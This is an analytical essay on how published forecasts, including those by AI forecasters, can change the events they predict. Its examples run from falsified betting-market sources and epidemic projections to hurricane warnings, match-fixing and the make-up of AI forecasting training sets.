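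### When a forecast supplies the motive

None of the reports links a published AI forecast to any of these incidents. The suspected or stated motive was a bet, and a forecast by itself doesn't let anyone profit from a false entry. Even readers who want a forecast to come true usually have no access to the record.

Most betting markets are also too small to tempt someone with much to lose. Suppose an editor thinks there is an even chance that her employer would catch her making a false entry, which would cost her $200,000 in future earnings. She would need to win more than $100,000 to justify the financial risk. The median Polymarket market had only $5,817 in total trades, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), although a few very large ones raised the average to $108,866. A smaller win could tempt someone with less to lose, as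 $21,398 did in Paris if the winning bettor caused the spikes there.

A forecast can strengthen the motive to falsify a record by drawing more money into a market, as the dispute over Fabian's report did, or by changing the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an unlikely event happens costs 30 cents, and a trusted AI system then publishes a forecast of 3%. Traders sell until the contract costs 3 cents. Someone able to falsify the record could have made a profit of about $2.30 per dollar staked at the old price, and can make about $32 at the new one, as long as other traders will take the opposite side. If that led someone to falsify the record, the forecast would be self-defeating even though it was right about the event. The 33,000% return on Myrnohrad implies a price of about 0.3 cents.

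The attention a forecast draws can motivate people to influence the result even if they haven't bet on it. Fans who read that their favourite singer has a 45% chance of reaching number one might buy fake streams out of loyalty. A forecasting company whose prominent forecast is about to fail might press the source to reconsider a doubtful entry, to protect its reputation. Bettors already do this. Știrile ProTV, citing The Guardian, describes Polymarket users discussing how to contact the Institute for the Study of War about its map of Kostyantynivka, where over $500,000 depended on who controlled the railway station. Complaining about a map is legitimate, but an editor who hears only from people who want the same answer may lean towards it.

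For most questions, the risk that a published forecast leads someone to alter the resolution source is probably tiny. If publishing a forecast doubled the chance of a false entry from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000, the probability of the answer would change by at most 0.01 percentage points. The change could be much larger for a question with an easily altered source and millions of dollars bet on it.

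### Signs of a weak source

The clearest warning sign is that one person or one instrument can settle the answer. One edit was enough to settle it in Myrnohrad, and one weather station's reading was enough in Paris. If the Paris question had used the median of three stations, a false reading at the airport would not have decided the answer.

Low traffic is another sign. A small addition changes a small total, as with the film that had 400 ratings, and an error on a page that few people visit may go unnoticed. Heavy traffic doesn't fully protect a source. ISW's map has a large and expert readership, but the false edit lasted long enough to settle the bet. Betting also attracts people who check the data. A Kalshi trader who studied Spotify's streaming figures alerted the company to the strange rise of "Earrings", but too late to stop the payout.

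People can more easily dispute how a question resolves when its wording leaves room for judgment. The missile question depended on whether an explosion came from a warhead or from debris, which the public could not easily check. A question about whether air-raid sirens sounded in Jerusalem that day would have been much harder to dispute, though it would have been about a different event.

A source is also weak if later corrections don't affect the answer. Polymarket paid out based on the map before ISW removed the edit, and Kalshi paid out based on the chart before Spotify removed the streams. But leaving a question open to corrections indefinitely would prolong the kind of pressure Fabian faced. A fixed waiting period of several days is a reasonable compromise. ISW now puts a note on its map while edits are under way and another when they are final, so a question can specify the final version.

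The monthly American jobs figure has few of these weaknesses. Government statisticians estimate it from a survey of more than 100,000 employers, and a reader who wants a higher number can't volunteer to take part. One false reply would barely change the total. The statisticians revise the figure in each of the next two months as more replies arrive, so whoever writes the question must specify which version counts. A government could still pressure its statisticians, but their organisation publishes its methods and has many staff who could object.

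Unlike the jobs survey, a fan-driven chart is open to anyone with an account, and fans can organise on the day they read the forecast. A source at Spotify said the company would add checks before publishing its charts, Music Business Worldwide reported. These may catch more fake streams, but they would not stop a forecast from changing the chart by leading thousands of real fans to play a song.

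## Epidemics, disasters and other harms that a warning can prevent

A forecast that an epidemic might kill thousands can be self-defeating, because people who read it usually try to stop the epidemic. If they succeed, the death toll is lower than forecast and the warning looks wrong. A music chart forecast can have the opposite effect, since fans who read that a song might reach number one can help it get there.

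The low death toll that critics cite against the forecast may therefore be a sign that the warning worked. But anyone whose alarming forecast fails can claim that people heeded it, so the claim needs checking.

### Forecasts and projections

*Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (van Basshuysen, White and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes predictions of what will happen from projections of what would happen under stated assumptions. In the paper's example, a doctor tells a patient that he will probably die of a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking and drinking and hardly exercises. If he changes his habits and lives, that doesn't show that the doctor was wrong.

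Forecasting questions are normally about what will actually happen, so a forecaster predicting whether an epidemic will pass 100,000 cases has to allow for the likely response to it. Someone who answers with a projection that assumes no response will usually be too pessimistic.

A projection can differ from the outcome for several reasons. Suppose researchers project 100,000 cases if nobody responds, but only 25,000 people fall ill. The table uses invented numbers to divide the difference of 75,000 cases among the possible causes.

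| Reason for the gap | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model was wrong, and there would have been only 60,000 cases without any response | 40,000 |
| People would have responded to the epidemic even if nobody had published the projection | 30,000 |
| People responded more because of the projection | 5,000 |

Only the last row measures the effect of publishing. In a real epidemic, researchers know the projected 100,000 and the actual 25,000 but have to estimate the figures in between.

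### The 2014 Ebola projection

In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). It estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, if there were no further interventions and no changes in behaviour, such as safer burials. *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), a CDC update, gave the reported total on 25 January as 22,092 cases even with Guinea included, about one twenty-fifth of the projected 550,000.

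CDC wanted the projection to prompt action, and its director issued a statement with it calling that week's meetings in New York and Washington a critical opportunity for more international commitments. Meltzer and colleagues also modelled a response in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home by late December. The epidemic would then be almost over by 20 January, but each month's delay would roughly triple the number of daily cases at the peak. They added that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as governments and international organisations carried out their plans.

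When CDC (2014) revised its estimates in December, it credited the better outlook to new treatment units, home care kits, community education and changes in people's behaviour. It did not estimate how much each of these contributed, or how much of the revision was due to model error.

It is hard to give the projection itself much credit, because CDC published it on 26 September, after new cases in Liberia had peaked. *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2014) puts that peak in the week of 14 to 20 September, and *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa*, which counts only confirmed cases, puts it in the first week of September. Liberia probably accounted for most of the 550,000 projected cases, since it had three-quarters of the cases that CDC expected by the end of September and its cases were doubling faster than Sierra Leone's. The projection could have helped more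 in Sierra Leone, where cases peaked in November.

The date of Liberia's turning point is uncertain because reports of cases arrived late and missed many patients. *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, a simulation study, estimated that each patient in Liberia was infecting more than two others until mid-October. If that is right, the projection had a few weeks to influence the epidemic before the turning point. However, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the earlier peak in reported cases.

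Model error also seems to have been large. In one of Meltzer and colleagues' scenarios, treatment units began to expand on 23 September and held 70% of patients by late December, but cases still peaked at 1,335 a day. The worst actual week brought 509 new cases in Liberia and 748 in Sierra Leone, which is about 180 a day even if both peaks had come in the same week. The scenario's peak was about seven times too high, even though it assumed a substantial response. Some of that excess may be because the real response was faster than the scenario assumed, especially by families who changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead.

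The model had been accurate over short periods, with estimates for early to mid-September within 9% of the reported cases in each country. Over several months, though, a small error in the growth rate leads to a large error in the projected number of cases. For example, 8,000 cases at the end of September would grow to about 390,000 by 20 January if they doubled every 20 days, but to about 106,000 if they doubled every 30 days. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to limit such projections to about three months, but theirs ran almost five months past the last data they used.

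Other researchers were less sure that the growth would continue. Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, reported that different models produced different results for Liberia. Unlike CDC's projection, *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* used a model in which behaviour and interventions changed over time.

Nobody appears to have estimated how much each cause contributed to the 25-fold gap. The response to the epidemic clearly mattered, but the timing of Liberia's peak suggests that much of that response was under way before CDC published anything. The effect of the projection was probably a small part of the gap.

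### Imperial College's Report 9

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London published Report 9, which projected how COVID-19 would spread in Britain and the United States under various policies. One graph showed that even with measures to slow the epidemic, projected demand for critical care beds far exceeded supply. The researchers concluded that only much stricter measures to suppress the virus would work.

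The Imperial report seems to have influenced the British government's scientific advisers. By 9 March, their committee, SAGE, had recommended that the government choose a combination of measures from a range of options. SAGE discussed the report on 16 March and two days later advised closing schools immediately. The government also changed its strategy on 16 March and adopted almost all of the Imperial team's recommendations within days. Van Basshuysen and colleagues consider these effects well documented, but are less certain that the report also changed the public's behaviour directly.

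If so, the report made a very high death toll less likely and school closures by the end of March more likely. Similarly, a forecast that a bank will fail can prompt a rescue.

Britain might have imposed strict measures without the report, since the advice was already becoming stricter, but acting even a few days earlier could have mattered. If infections double every four days, starting a lockdown eight days earlier means that only a quarter as many people are infected when it begins.

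Van Basshuysen and colleagues do not estimate how much of the gap between the worst projections and the actual outcome came from the response. They argue that critics who called the model too pessimistic often compared the outcome with a scenario the government had deliberately avoided. A fairer test compares the outcome with the scenario closest to the policies Britain adopted.

That test has problems too. One of the most influential numbers in the model was how much people would reduce their contacts under social distancing. Report 9 also made no allowance for people who stayed at home without being told to, as many did in various countries. Its scenario without government measures would therefore probably have overstated deaths even if the government had done nothing. Some people may have become cautious because they read the projections, and others because they knew infections were rising.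 Only the first group's caution was an effect of the report, but both groups made the model look too pessimistic.

A successful warning may also make people less willing to believe the next one. In autumn 2020, as a second wave grew, SAGE again used model projections and called with increasing urgency for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown, but the government refused. Van Basshuysen and colleagues suggest that scepticism about the Imperial projections may have contributed to the refusal. This is speculation, and the government had other reasons to avoid a lockdown, including the cost.

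A warning that nobody acts on doesn't affect the outcome, so its accuracy depends only on how well the forecaster understood the danger. If a forecaster's warnings of a 60% risk come true 60% of the time, people may therefore be ignoring them.

### The hazard and the harm

A hurricane follows the same path whether or not anyone forecasts it, but people who read the forecast can board up their windows or leave. A published forecast can therefore affect the answer to a question about deaths or damage, but not to one about where the storm will make landfall or how strong its winds will be.

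In *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, Molina and Rudik (2024) measured how forecast errors affected damage from the 31 hurricanes that hit the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. They compared errors across counties while allowing for the wind and rain each county experienced. If the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, an error of up to two hurricane categories, damage in the county was $220 million higher than with a perfect forecast, or more than $5,500 per resident. Federal spending on recovery was another $20 million higher.

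This is partly because the federal government sends money to places where forecasters expect a severe storm. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more for protection before landfall than counties with a milder forecast. Before Hurricane Irma, for example, Miami-Dade County received over $13 million, which helped pay for more than 9,500 hours of police overtime for evacuations and other work.

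Errors in forecast hurricane wind speed fell from between 13 and 20 miles per hour before 2007 to between 9 and 13 from 2013, according to the NBER working paper *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*. Molina and Rudik estimate in the paper that forecast improvements since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or about $2 billion per hurricane. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the forecasting service, funded the research. The estimate is still plausible, because counties need to know a storm is coming to prepare for it.

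A saving of that size can easily change the answer to a question about costs. Suppose a hurricane would cost $10.5 billion on average with the older forecasts and $8.5 billion with the newer ones, and the uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $3 billion. The chance that the cost exceeds $9 billion falls from 69% to 43%. That drop comes from improving an official forecast that nearly everyone at risk can see. An AI forecast that only repeated the official one would have hardly any effect.

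Ordinary temperature forecasts save lives in the same way. Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine (2023), in *Fatal Errors*, compared all deaths in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the previous day's temperature forecasts. More people died when the forecast was too mild, and extreme heat killed fewer people when forecasters had predicted it. Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the forecast errors would save 2,200 lives a year. They also found that people changed their electricity use and daily activities in response to forecasts, which suggests that the forecasts themselves affected the number of deaths.

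Forecasts that were too extreme did not reduce deaths. If this also holds for deliberate exaggeration, a forecaster can't save lives by adding a few degrees to every forecast, but can cause deaths by subtracting them. A single influence slope would not capture this difference. After allowing for the costs of acting on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues valued halving forecast errors at $2.1 billion a year, about a tenth of the value they placed on the lives it would save.

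Some AI systems forecast the harm as well as the hazard. *Modular Deep-Learning-Based Early Warning System for Deadly Heatwave Prediction* (2025) presents one that aims to predict which heatwaves will kill people. Warnings that save lives could make such a system harder to train. If a city opens cooling centres after each warning and few people die, those heatwaves will look harmless in the new data. A model trained on that data without a record of the city's response may learn to stop warning about similar heatwaves.

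### An outbreak with no correct forecast

Suppose a disease outbreak has a 60% chance of happening if the published forecast is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, the authorities act and the chance falls to 20%. As with the minister's tax described earlier, no published forecast can match the chance that results from publishing it.

The forecaster can still look for the lowest score. If the forecast is p and the chance after publication is r, the expected Brier score is

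r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even if the forecaster knows r. The second is the penalty for publishing something other than r.

| Published forecast | Chance of an outbreak after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.400 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.280 |
| 49% | 60% | 0.252 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.250 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.320 |

The forecaster gets the best score by publishing exactly 50%, which is 30 percentage points too high. Publishing 50% instead of 49% improves the score by only 0.002 but reduces the chance of an outbreak by 40 percentage points.

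The result also depends on how high the forecast must be before the authorities act. If they act at 45%, publishing 45% gives a score of 0.223 and publishing 44% gives 0.266, so the better score again comes with the safer outcome. But if they act only at 55%, publishing 54% gives 0.244 and publishing 55% gives 0.283. A forecaster who cares only about the score will then publish 54%, the authorities will not act, and the chance of an outbreak will remain 60%.

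Correcting the forecaster's apparent bias can be dangerous. Suppose outbreaks followed only 20% of the time when a system forecast a 50% chance, so its developer adjusts it to publish 20% instead. The authorities, who had been acting on the 50% forecasts, stop acting, and outbreaks follow 60% of the time.

Randomising the forecast, as Perdomo suggests, can avoid the bias, but it can also lead to more outbreaks. If the forecaster publishes 50% a quarter of the time and 49% otherwise, outbreaks occur half the time, compared with 20% of the time if the forecaster always publishes 50%.

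Publishing both numbers would be more useful: a 60% chance if the authorities do nothing and a 20% chance if they act. Both remain correct after people read them. But each outbreak season tests only one of them, so if the authorities always act, nobody will find out whether the 60% was right.

### When a poor prognosis comes true

A forecast of harm can also be self-fulfilling if it persuades people that trying to prevent the harm is pointless. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two medical examples. If a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

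*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of how such a model could harm patients and still look accurate. Because radiotherapy has side effects, a hospital wants to give it to fewer of its dying cancer patients. It uses a model to predict which of them will survive for six months, and treats only those with the best prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But their tumours respond better to it, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients it would have helped most.

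The table adds invented survival rates. The two groups are equally large, and before the hospital introduced the model it treated everyone.

| Tumour | Six-month survival before the model | Six-month survival after the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 40% | 25% |
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |

Researchers often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prognosis than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Here the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the difference between the groups has grown, so the model appears to have improved even though more patients are dying.

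Comparing the predicted percentages with actual survival rates would reveal a change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 25% now survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new patients, it will predict 25%, and that will be correct for as long as doctors withhold the treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that, in their setting, if a model's percentages are accurate both before and after doctors start using it, the model has not changed any outcomes.

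Van Amsterdam and colleagues cite the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to limit aggressive treatment. It may spare many patients unpleasant treatment that is unlikely to help them. The paper's evidence that a prognosis can harm patients comes from mathematics and simulations, and it does not measure how often real patients die because of one.

A hospital could measure that with a randomised trial. It would calculate a prognosis for every patient but show it to the doctors of only half of them. If patients with a poor prognosis died more often when their doctors had seen it, the forecast would be the likely cause. Researchers can't run the same trial on a national epidemic, because there is only one epidemic and everyone can read the forecast.

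## Questions that forecasts can hardly influence

A question is insulated if publishing a forecast would hardly change the probability of any answer. This can be because nobody can affect the event, as with an eclipse, because the answer is already fixed but unpublished, or because the people involved are already trying as hard as they can to beat each other. A question about the size of an epidemic may not be insulated, because the epidemic may shrink if people read a warning about it.

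### Events that nobody can affect

A question is insulated if everyone on Earth could read a forecast, try to make it wrong, and still fail. People could do nothing about an eclipse or a large natural earthquake, and almost nothing about tomorrow's temperature except tamper with the thermometer. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains AI agents on events due the next day. One of its example questions, whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be 84 to 85°F, is insulated in this sense.

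A forecast could slightly change the chance of some earthquakes. In the 2010s, oil and gas companies in Oklahoma set off many earthquakes by pumping wastewater deep underground, and the state's regulator made them pump less. Suppose a region averages three earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more a year, and would average half as many if companies cut back on pumping. If the earthquakes strike at random, the chance of at least one in the next three months is 53% without a cutback and 31% with one. A forecast that made an immediate cutback five percentage points more likely would lower the chance of an earthquake by about one point. The true effect would probably be smaller, because the pressure underground takes time to fall.

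### Figures that are settled but unpublished

American statisticians publish each month's inflation figure around the middle of the next month. A forecast published between the end of the month and the release comes too late to affect the figure, because shops have already charged the prices it measures. More generally, a forecast can hardly influence a question if the answer would stay the same even if everyone except the people compiling it stopped what they were doing. This is true of an election result once the polls close, but not of how share prices will react to the inflation figure, because traders can still act on a forecast.

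Statistics that are revised after publication are a harder case. Suppose the question is whether American employers added more than 100,000 jobs in September, according to the figures available on 1 March. The first estimate was 105,000. Late replies from employers could push the figure below 100,000. Seasonal adjustment could too, because statisticians estimate what is normal for September partly from data for later months, including hiring that has not happened yet.

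The answer is therefore uncertain, but a forecast can hardly influence it. The late replies describe hiring that has already happened, and one forecast is very unlikely to change enough later hiring to affect the seasonal adjustment. Using the first published figure would remove even that small influence.

### Opponents who are already trying their hardest

Both teams in a cup final can read the odds, so reach may be close to 1. But a team with a 30% chance of winning can do little except try to win, which both teams were already going to do, so outcome elasticity is close to zero. The test is whether anyone on either side would play differently, or pick a different team, if they believed a different forecast.

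A published forecast can influence a sports match even when the result is hard to predict. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, points out that sports use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. This makes results uncertain, but it also means that a small change in effort can decide a match, just as a few votes can decide a close election. A match is protected from a forecast's influence only while both sides are already trying as hard as they can.

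A basketball team that is unlikely to reach the play-offs has less reason to win, so it may rest its best player. In leagues where weak teams get an early choice of new players, it may even gain by losing. Suppose the team has a 45% chance of winning its next game with its star and 30% without him. If a forecast of its play-off chances makes the coach ten percentage points more likely to rest him, the team's chance of winning falls by 1.5 points. Coaches probably give such forecasts little weight, though, because they know their teams better than most forecasters do.

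### Why a foul is easier to change than a result

Several recent betting prosecutions involved players who changed a small part of a game. In 2024, Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors left two basketball games early so that gamblers could win bets that he would score fewer points than bookmakers expected. He left the second game after less than three minutes, according to CBS Sports' *Jontay Porter, amid lifetime ban from NBA for gambling*. He said he was ill, and neither his teammates nor his opponents could make him keep playing. Associated Press' *Second gambler admits trying to cash in on scheme* (2024) reported that Porter and two gamblers had pleaded guilty.

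In Australia, the football captain Ulises Davila pleaded guilty to corrupting bets on yellow cards. He had paid two teammates A$10,000 each to get yellow cards. A magistrate fined him A$11,000 and said his conduct had not affected the score of any game, according to Bolza and Wark's *Former A-League star spared jail over betting scandal*. A player can get a yellow card by shoving an opponent, and the other team has no reason to stop him.

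Changing the score is harder, even for players who take bribes. In basketball, bookmakers set a point spread, roughly the margin by which they expect the favourite to win, and people bet on whether the actual margin will be larger. Jalen Smith admitted bribing American college players to make their teams lose by more than the spread. *Jalen Smith Pleads Guilty to Bribery and Point-Shaving Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, says the scheme involved more than 39 players and 29 games. Tupikova (2026) reported in *NCAA Point-Shaving Fixer Jalen Smith Sentenced to Six Years* that a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

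Smith and the other fixers generally chose underdogs, which were likely to lose anyway. Even so, one game was tied around half-time, and Smith texted the player he had bribed to complain that it needed to be "a blowout". In another game, fixers allegedly bet $247,000 against La Salle University and offered its players bribes to underperform in the first half. PhillyVoice reported that the bets lost.

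The table compares how much one player could affect three outcomes if he tried. The team is a 15-point underdog, the final margin has a standard deviation of 11 points, and the player can worsen his team's margin by four points. These numbers and the chances of a yellow card in a football match are invented.

| Outcome | Chance normally | Chance if one player tries to change it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
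| The player gets a yellow card | 15% | 95% | +80 points |
| The underdog loses by more than the spread | 50% | 64% | +14 points |
| The underdog wins | 8.6% | 4.2% | −4.4 points |

A baseball pitcher has nearly as much control over a single pitch, but the batter can still change the result by swinging. Prosecutors accuse Emmanuel Clase of the Cleveland Guardians of agreeing with gamblers to throw certain pitches outside the strike zone, where umpires call them balls if the batter doesn't swing. According to the indictment, one of these bets failed because the batter swung (FanSided, *All the pitches, parlays and puppy emojis*). Clase has pleaded not guilty, and in December 2026 the jury told the judge that it had reached an impasse (Associated Press, *Jury in betting trial of Guardians' pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz*, 2026).

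Published forecasts played no reported part in any of these cases. The cases show that outcome elasticity can be very high for a single play, but not that players respond to forecasts. A player who reads that he has a 60% chance of a yellow card gains nothing by getting one, and may play more carefully to avoid it. If one player in a thousand tried to change the outcome because of a forecast, the chance of a yellow card would rise by 0.08 percentage points and the underdog's chance of winning would fall by about 0.004 percentage points.

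### Courts, laboratories, battlefields and economies

Judges can read forecasts of their own rulings but probably make little use of them, because a judge who has studied a case learns little about the law from a forecast. A forecast can also have less time to influence a ruling than the publication date suggests. US Supreme Court justices usually vote privately within days of hearing a case, but may publish the decision months later. They can still change their minds after the vote, and their discussions are secret, so we can be only moderately confident that forecasts don't influence them.

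In lower courts, a forecast may affect the parties more than the judge. Suppose a company has a 20% chance of settling a lawsuit before the judge rules, and a 70% chance of losing if it doesn't settle. The chance of a ruling against it is then 56%. If a pessimistic forecast raises the chance of a settlement to 30%, the chance of that ruling falls to 49%, although the judge's view of the case hasn't changed.

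Outcome elasticity is very small for a medical trial in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. Reading that the drug has an 80% chance of working doesn't change how well it works, and hopeful patients are equally likely to be in either group. One can be fairly sure that a forecast won't affect the result if the researchers fixed their method of analysis in advance. One can be less sure if they can choose among several analyses after seeing the data, because researchers who expect success may keep trying analyses until one shows it. A forecast could more easily influence whether the company announces the result by June, because managers can choose the date.

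Both sides in a battle are trying to win, as in a sports match, but generals hold troops in reserve and choose where to send them. A forecast that a town will fall could lead them to reinforce it or abandon it. They probably make little use of published forecasts because they have their own intelligence, but outsiders can't see how they reach their decisions, so confidence in this judgment should be low.

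A country's economic growth depends on millions of firms and households, so a single forecast usually reaches few of them and outcome elasticity is small. Suppose a forecast of recession reaches firms responsible for 1% of all spending, and they cut their spending by 1%. Total spending falls by 0.01%. If growth is expected to be exactly zero, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the chance that the economy shrinks rises by about 0.4 percentage points. We can be fairly confident that a single forecaster's effect is small, but less so if most large firms consult the same AI model.

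### How wording and dates change exposure

A forecast could influence the Dallas temperature question if it asked instead whether the city's schools will move their 18 April sports day indoors because of the heat. Officials will read a temperature forecast to make that decision. If they would move the event at 90°F, raising the forecast from 89°F to 90°F could change the answer without changing the temperature that day.

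A forecast that the home team will win a football match could affect whether its best striker starts far more than whether the team wins. A manager who reads that his team has a 95% chance of winning may rest the striker for a harder match next week, and the team might still be very likely to win without him.

Whether a forecast can influence an outcome depends partly on timing. A forecast of October's inflation is more likely to affect it in July, when companies have yet to set their autumn prices, than on 5 November, when October is over. Forecasts could also influence weather over a long enough period, since the average temperature in Dallas in the 2090s depends partly on how much carbon dioxide people emit before then. A developer who labels every weather question "safe" from influence and every political question "exposed" to it will therefore get some of them wrong.

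### What a model learns from insulated questions

A developer could train a forecaster mostly on weather, sport and unpublished statistics so that it has little opportunity to influence outcomes, but it may then learn less about politics and business. Predicting whether a coalition will collapse requires some understanding of what its members want and what they expect each other to do, which a model can't learn from temperature records.

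A model may also learn more slowly from sports results. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* compares skilled forecasts with guessing 50% every time. Skill improved the Brier score by 0.04 on sports results in one study and by 0.13 on Metaculus questions. A forecaster gains 0.04 by knowing that a team's chance of winning is 70% instead of 50%, and 0.13 by knowing that an event's chance is about 86%. If all questions had these probabilities, the skilled forecaster's lead would reach twice its standard error after about 84 sports results or about 15 Metaculus questions.

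In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested how luck affects training. He took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, treated each answer as a percentage chance, and drew a random yes or no with that chance. He then trained a small model on those outcomes instead of the correct answers. In one run, the model did nearly as well as a model trained on the correct answers. In another, with different random draws, it did little better than a model trained only to put its answers in the right format. Training on thousands of extra questions can reduce this problem, and sport is an easy source of them, but sports questions can't teach a model about politics.

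Some forecasting skills, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and avoiding overconfidence, probably transfer from one kind of question to another. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model trained only on invented sports scenarios also became more accurate on invented healthcare scenarios. The task was to estimate a hidden quantity, such as how well a treatment works, from a few observations. This is encouraging but weak evidence about real forecasting, because the same software generated both sets of scenarios and the model may have benefited from their similar structure. Also, neither set required the model to predict how politicians or companies would behave.

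FutureWorld also does not show whether training on weather and sport improves forecasts about politics and business. Han and colleagues report that three openly available models improved over successive rounds of training, but the questions were deliberately balanced across many subjects. A better test would be to train one copy of a model on weather and sport and another on the same number of questions about politics and business, then compare the two on new political and business questions.

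A developer may not have to exclude subjects such as politics for safety, because a model can be trained on questions that have already resolved. But Han and colleagues point out that earlier projects of this kind gave models evidence gathered in advance, so the models didn't learn what to search for. Levy partly avoided this by letting a model look up Wikipedia articles as they stood on the date of the forecast. That made training slower and more expensive, and Wikipedia covers only part of what a live forecaster could read.

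## Measuring the share of exposed questions in a training set

No developer of an AI forecaster appears to have reported how many of its training questions a published forecast could influence. Developers usually report the number and sources of their questions, and occasionally their topics. These details allow a rough guess at the exposed share, but a proper estimate requires labeling individual questions.

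For a question that resolved before training, the label describes what a forecast could have done if somebody had published it before the event. The label is useful because a developer who later switches to live training will probably use similar questions.

### What published training sets contain

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained an open model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions and let it search for evidence during training. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn news articles into a much larger set of questions, OpenForesight. *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers from Thinking Machines, uses questions from the benchmark Prophet Arena. The table compares these sets with three that appeared earlier.

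| Training set | Questions | Source | Topics | Time from forecast to answer | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket set, Turtel and colleagues | 10,000, plus about 100,000 synthetic | Polymarket and a language model | Not published | Random date between opening and scheduled close | Yes-or-no questions |
| *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | News articles | Politics, economics and companies, without shares | Days to several weeks | Answer must be clear |
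| Mantic, Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | A language model | Not published | Not published | Form "Will this happen before that date?" |
| OpenForesight, Chandak and colleagues | 52,183, plus 2,000 from Metaculus | News articles | Not published | Model sees no news from the last month | No numerical answers |
| Polymarket set, Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Polymarket | 40% politics, 34% crypto and finance, 26% other | 7 to 90 days | At least $5,000 traded, odds of 10 to 90% |
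| Prophet Arena subset, Thinking Machines | 1,024 | Kalshi | Not published | Earliest available date for each question | Event closed before 20 October 2025 |

The mix of topics probably varies widely between these sets. According to *OpenForecaster*, a post about the OpenForesight project, 81% of Prophet Arena's questions are about sport. Questions written from the news may also include a lot of sport. Chandak and colleagues tested their model on 207 questions from The Guardian, 67 of which came from its sport and football sections. Their training questions came from other outlets, mainly Forbes and the Hindustan Times, so the share of sport there could be quite different.

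*Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) comes closest to counting exposed questions. Its dataset contains 6,150 resolved markets in which users asked about their own futures, selected from 194,347 markets on Manifold, a site where people bet with play money. A typical question was whether the user would go to the gym three times that week. The user largely controls the answer to such a question, and in 60% of these markets the user who asked it also traded, and so must have seen the odds.

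Those 6,150 markets are about 3% of the total, but that is not an estimate of the exposed share. The count includes some outcomes that depend on other people, such as whether a university admits the user, and it leaves out decisions by anyone other than the market's creator.

### How filters change exposure

Developers filter questions to train a more accurate forecaster. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the OpenForesight paper, reports that training on the uncurated questions made the model worse. Any effect of filtering on the share of exposed questions is a by-product, and a filter that improves training can still raise that share.

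Afifi and colleagues required at least $5,000 in trades, close to the $5,817 median for Polymarket's political markets. A filter at that level would remove nearly half of those markets. The remaining questions have more followers, so a forecast about them is more likely to reach someone who can affect the answer. They also attract more rival forecasts, which reduces the influence of each one.

The second filter kept only questions with a probability between 10% and 90% on the forecast date. This removes many of the questions that a forecast is least able to influence. In the earlier central bank example, a forecast changed the chance of a cut by two percentage points if the decision was evenly balanced, but by only about 0.2 points if it was nearly settled. At a probability of 10%, the edge of the filter, the change would be 0.9 points.

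The third filter kept questions with 7 to 90 days left, which excludes distant milestones and last-minute decisions. Turtel and colleagues (2025) quote a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference that day. It could not have passed this filter, even though a speaker can easily change the outcome by repeating the word. The time limit therefore removes some highly exposed questions along with others whose answers are already fixed.

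In a hypothetical set of 10,000 questions, 2,000 are exposed and 8,000 are insulated. If the filters keep 60% of the exposed questions and 20% of the insulated ones, 1,200 exposed and 1,600 insulated questions remain. Filtering has raised the exposed share from 20% to 43%, even though nobody chose questions for their exposure.

Other filters have a less predictable effect. Chandak and colleagues removed questions with numerical answers, which cut their set from 150,500 questions to 62,279. This excluded questions about how many people would watch a video, which readers can influence, but also questions about temperatures, which they can't. In about 45% of the questions, the answer is a person's name. That person could be a president's choice of minister or the winner of a tennis match.

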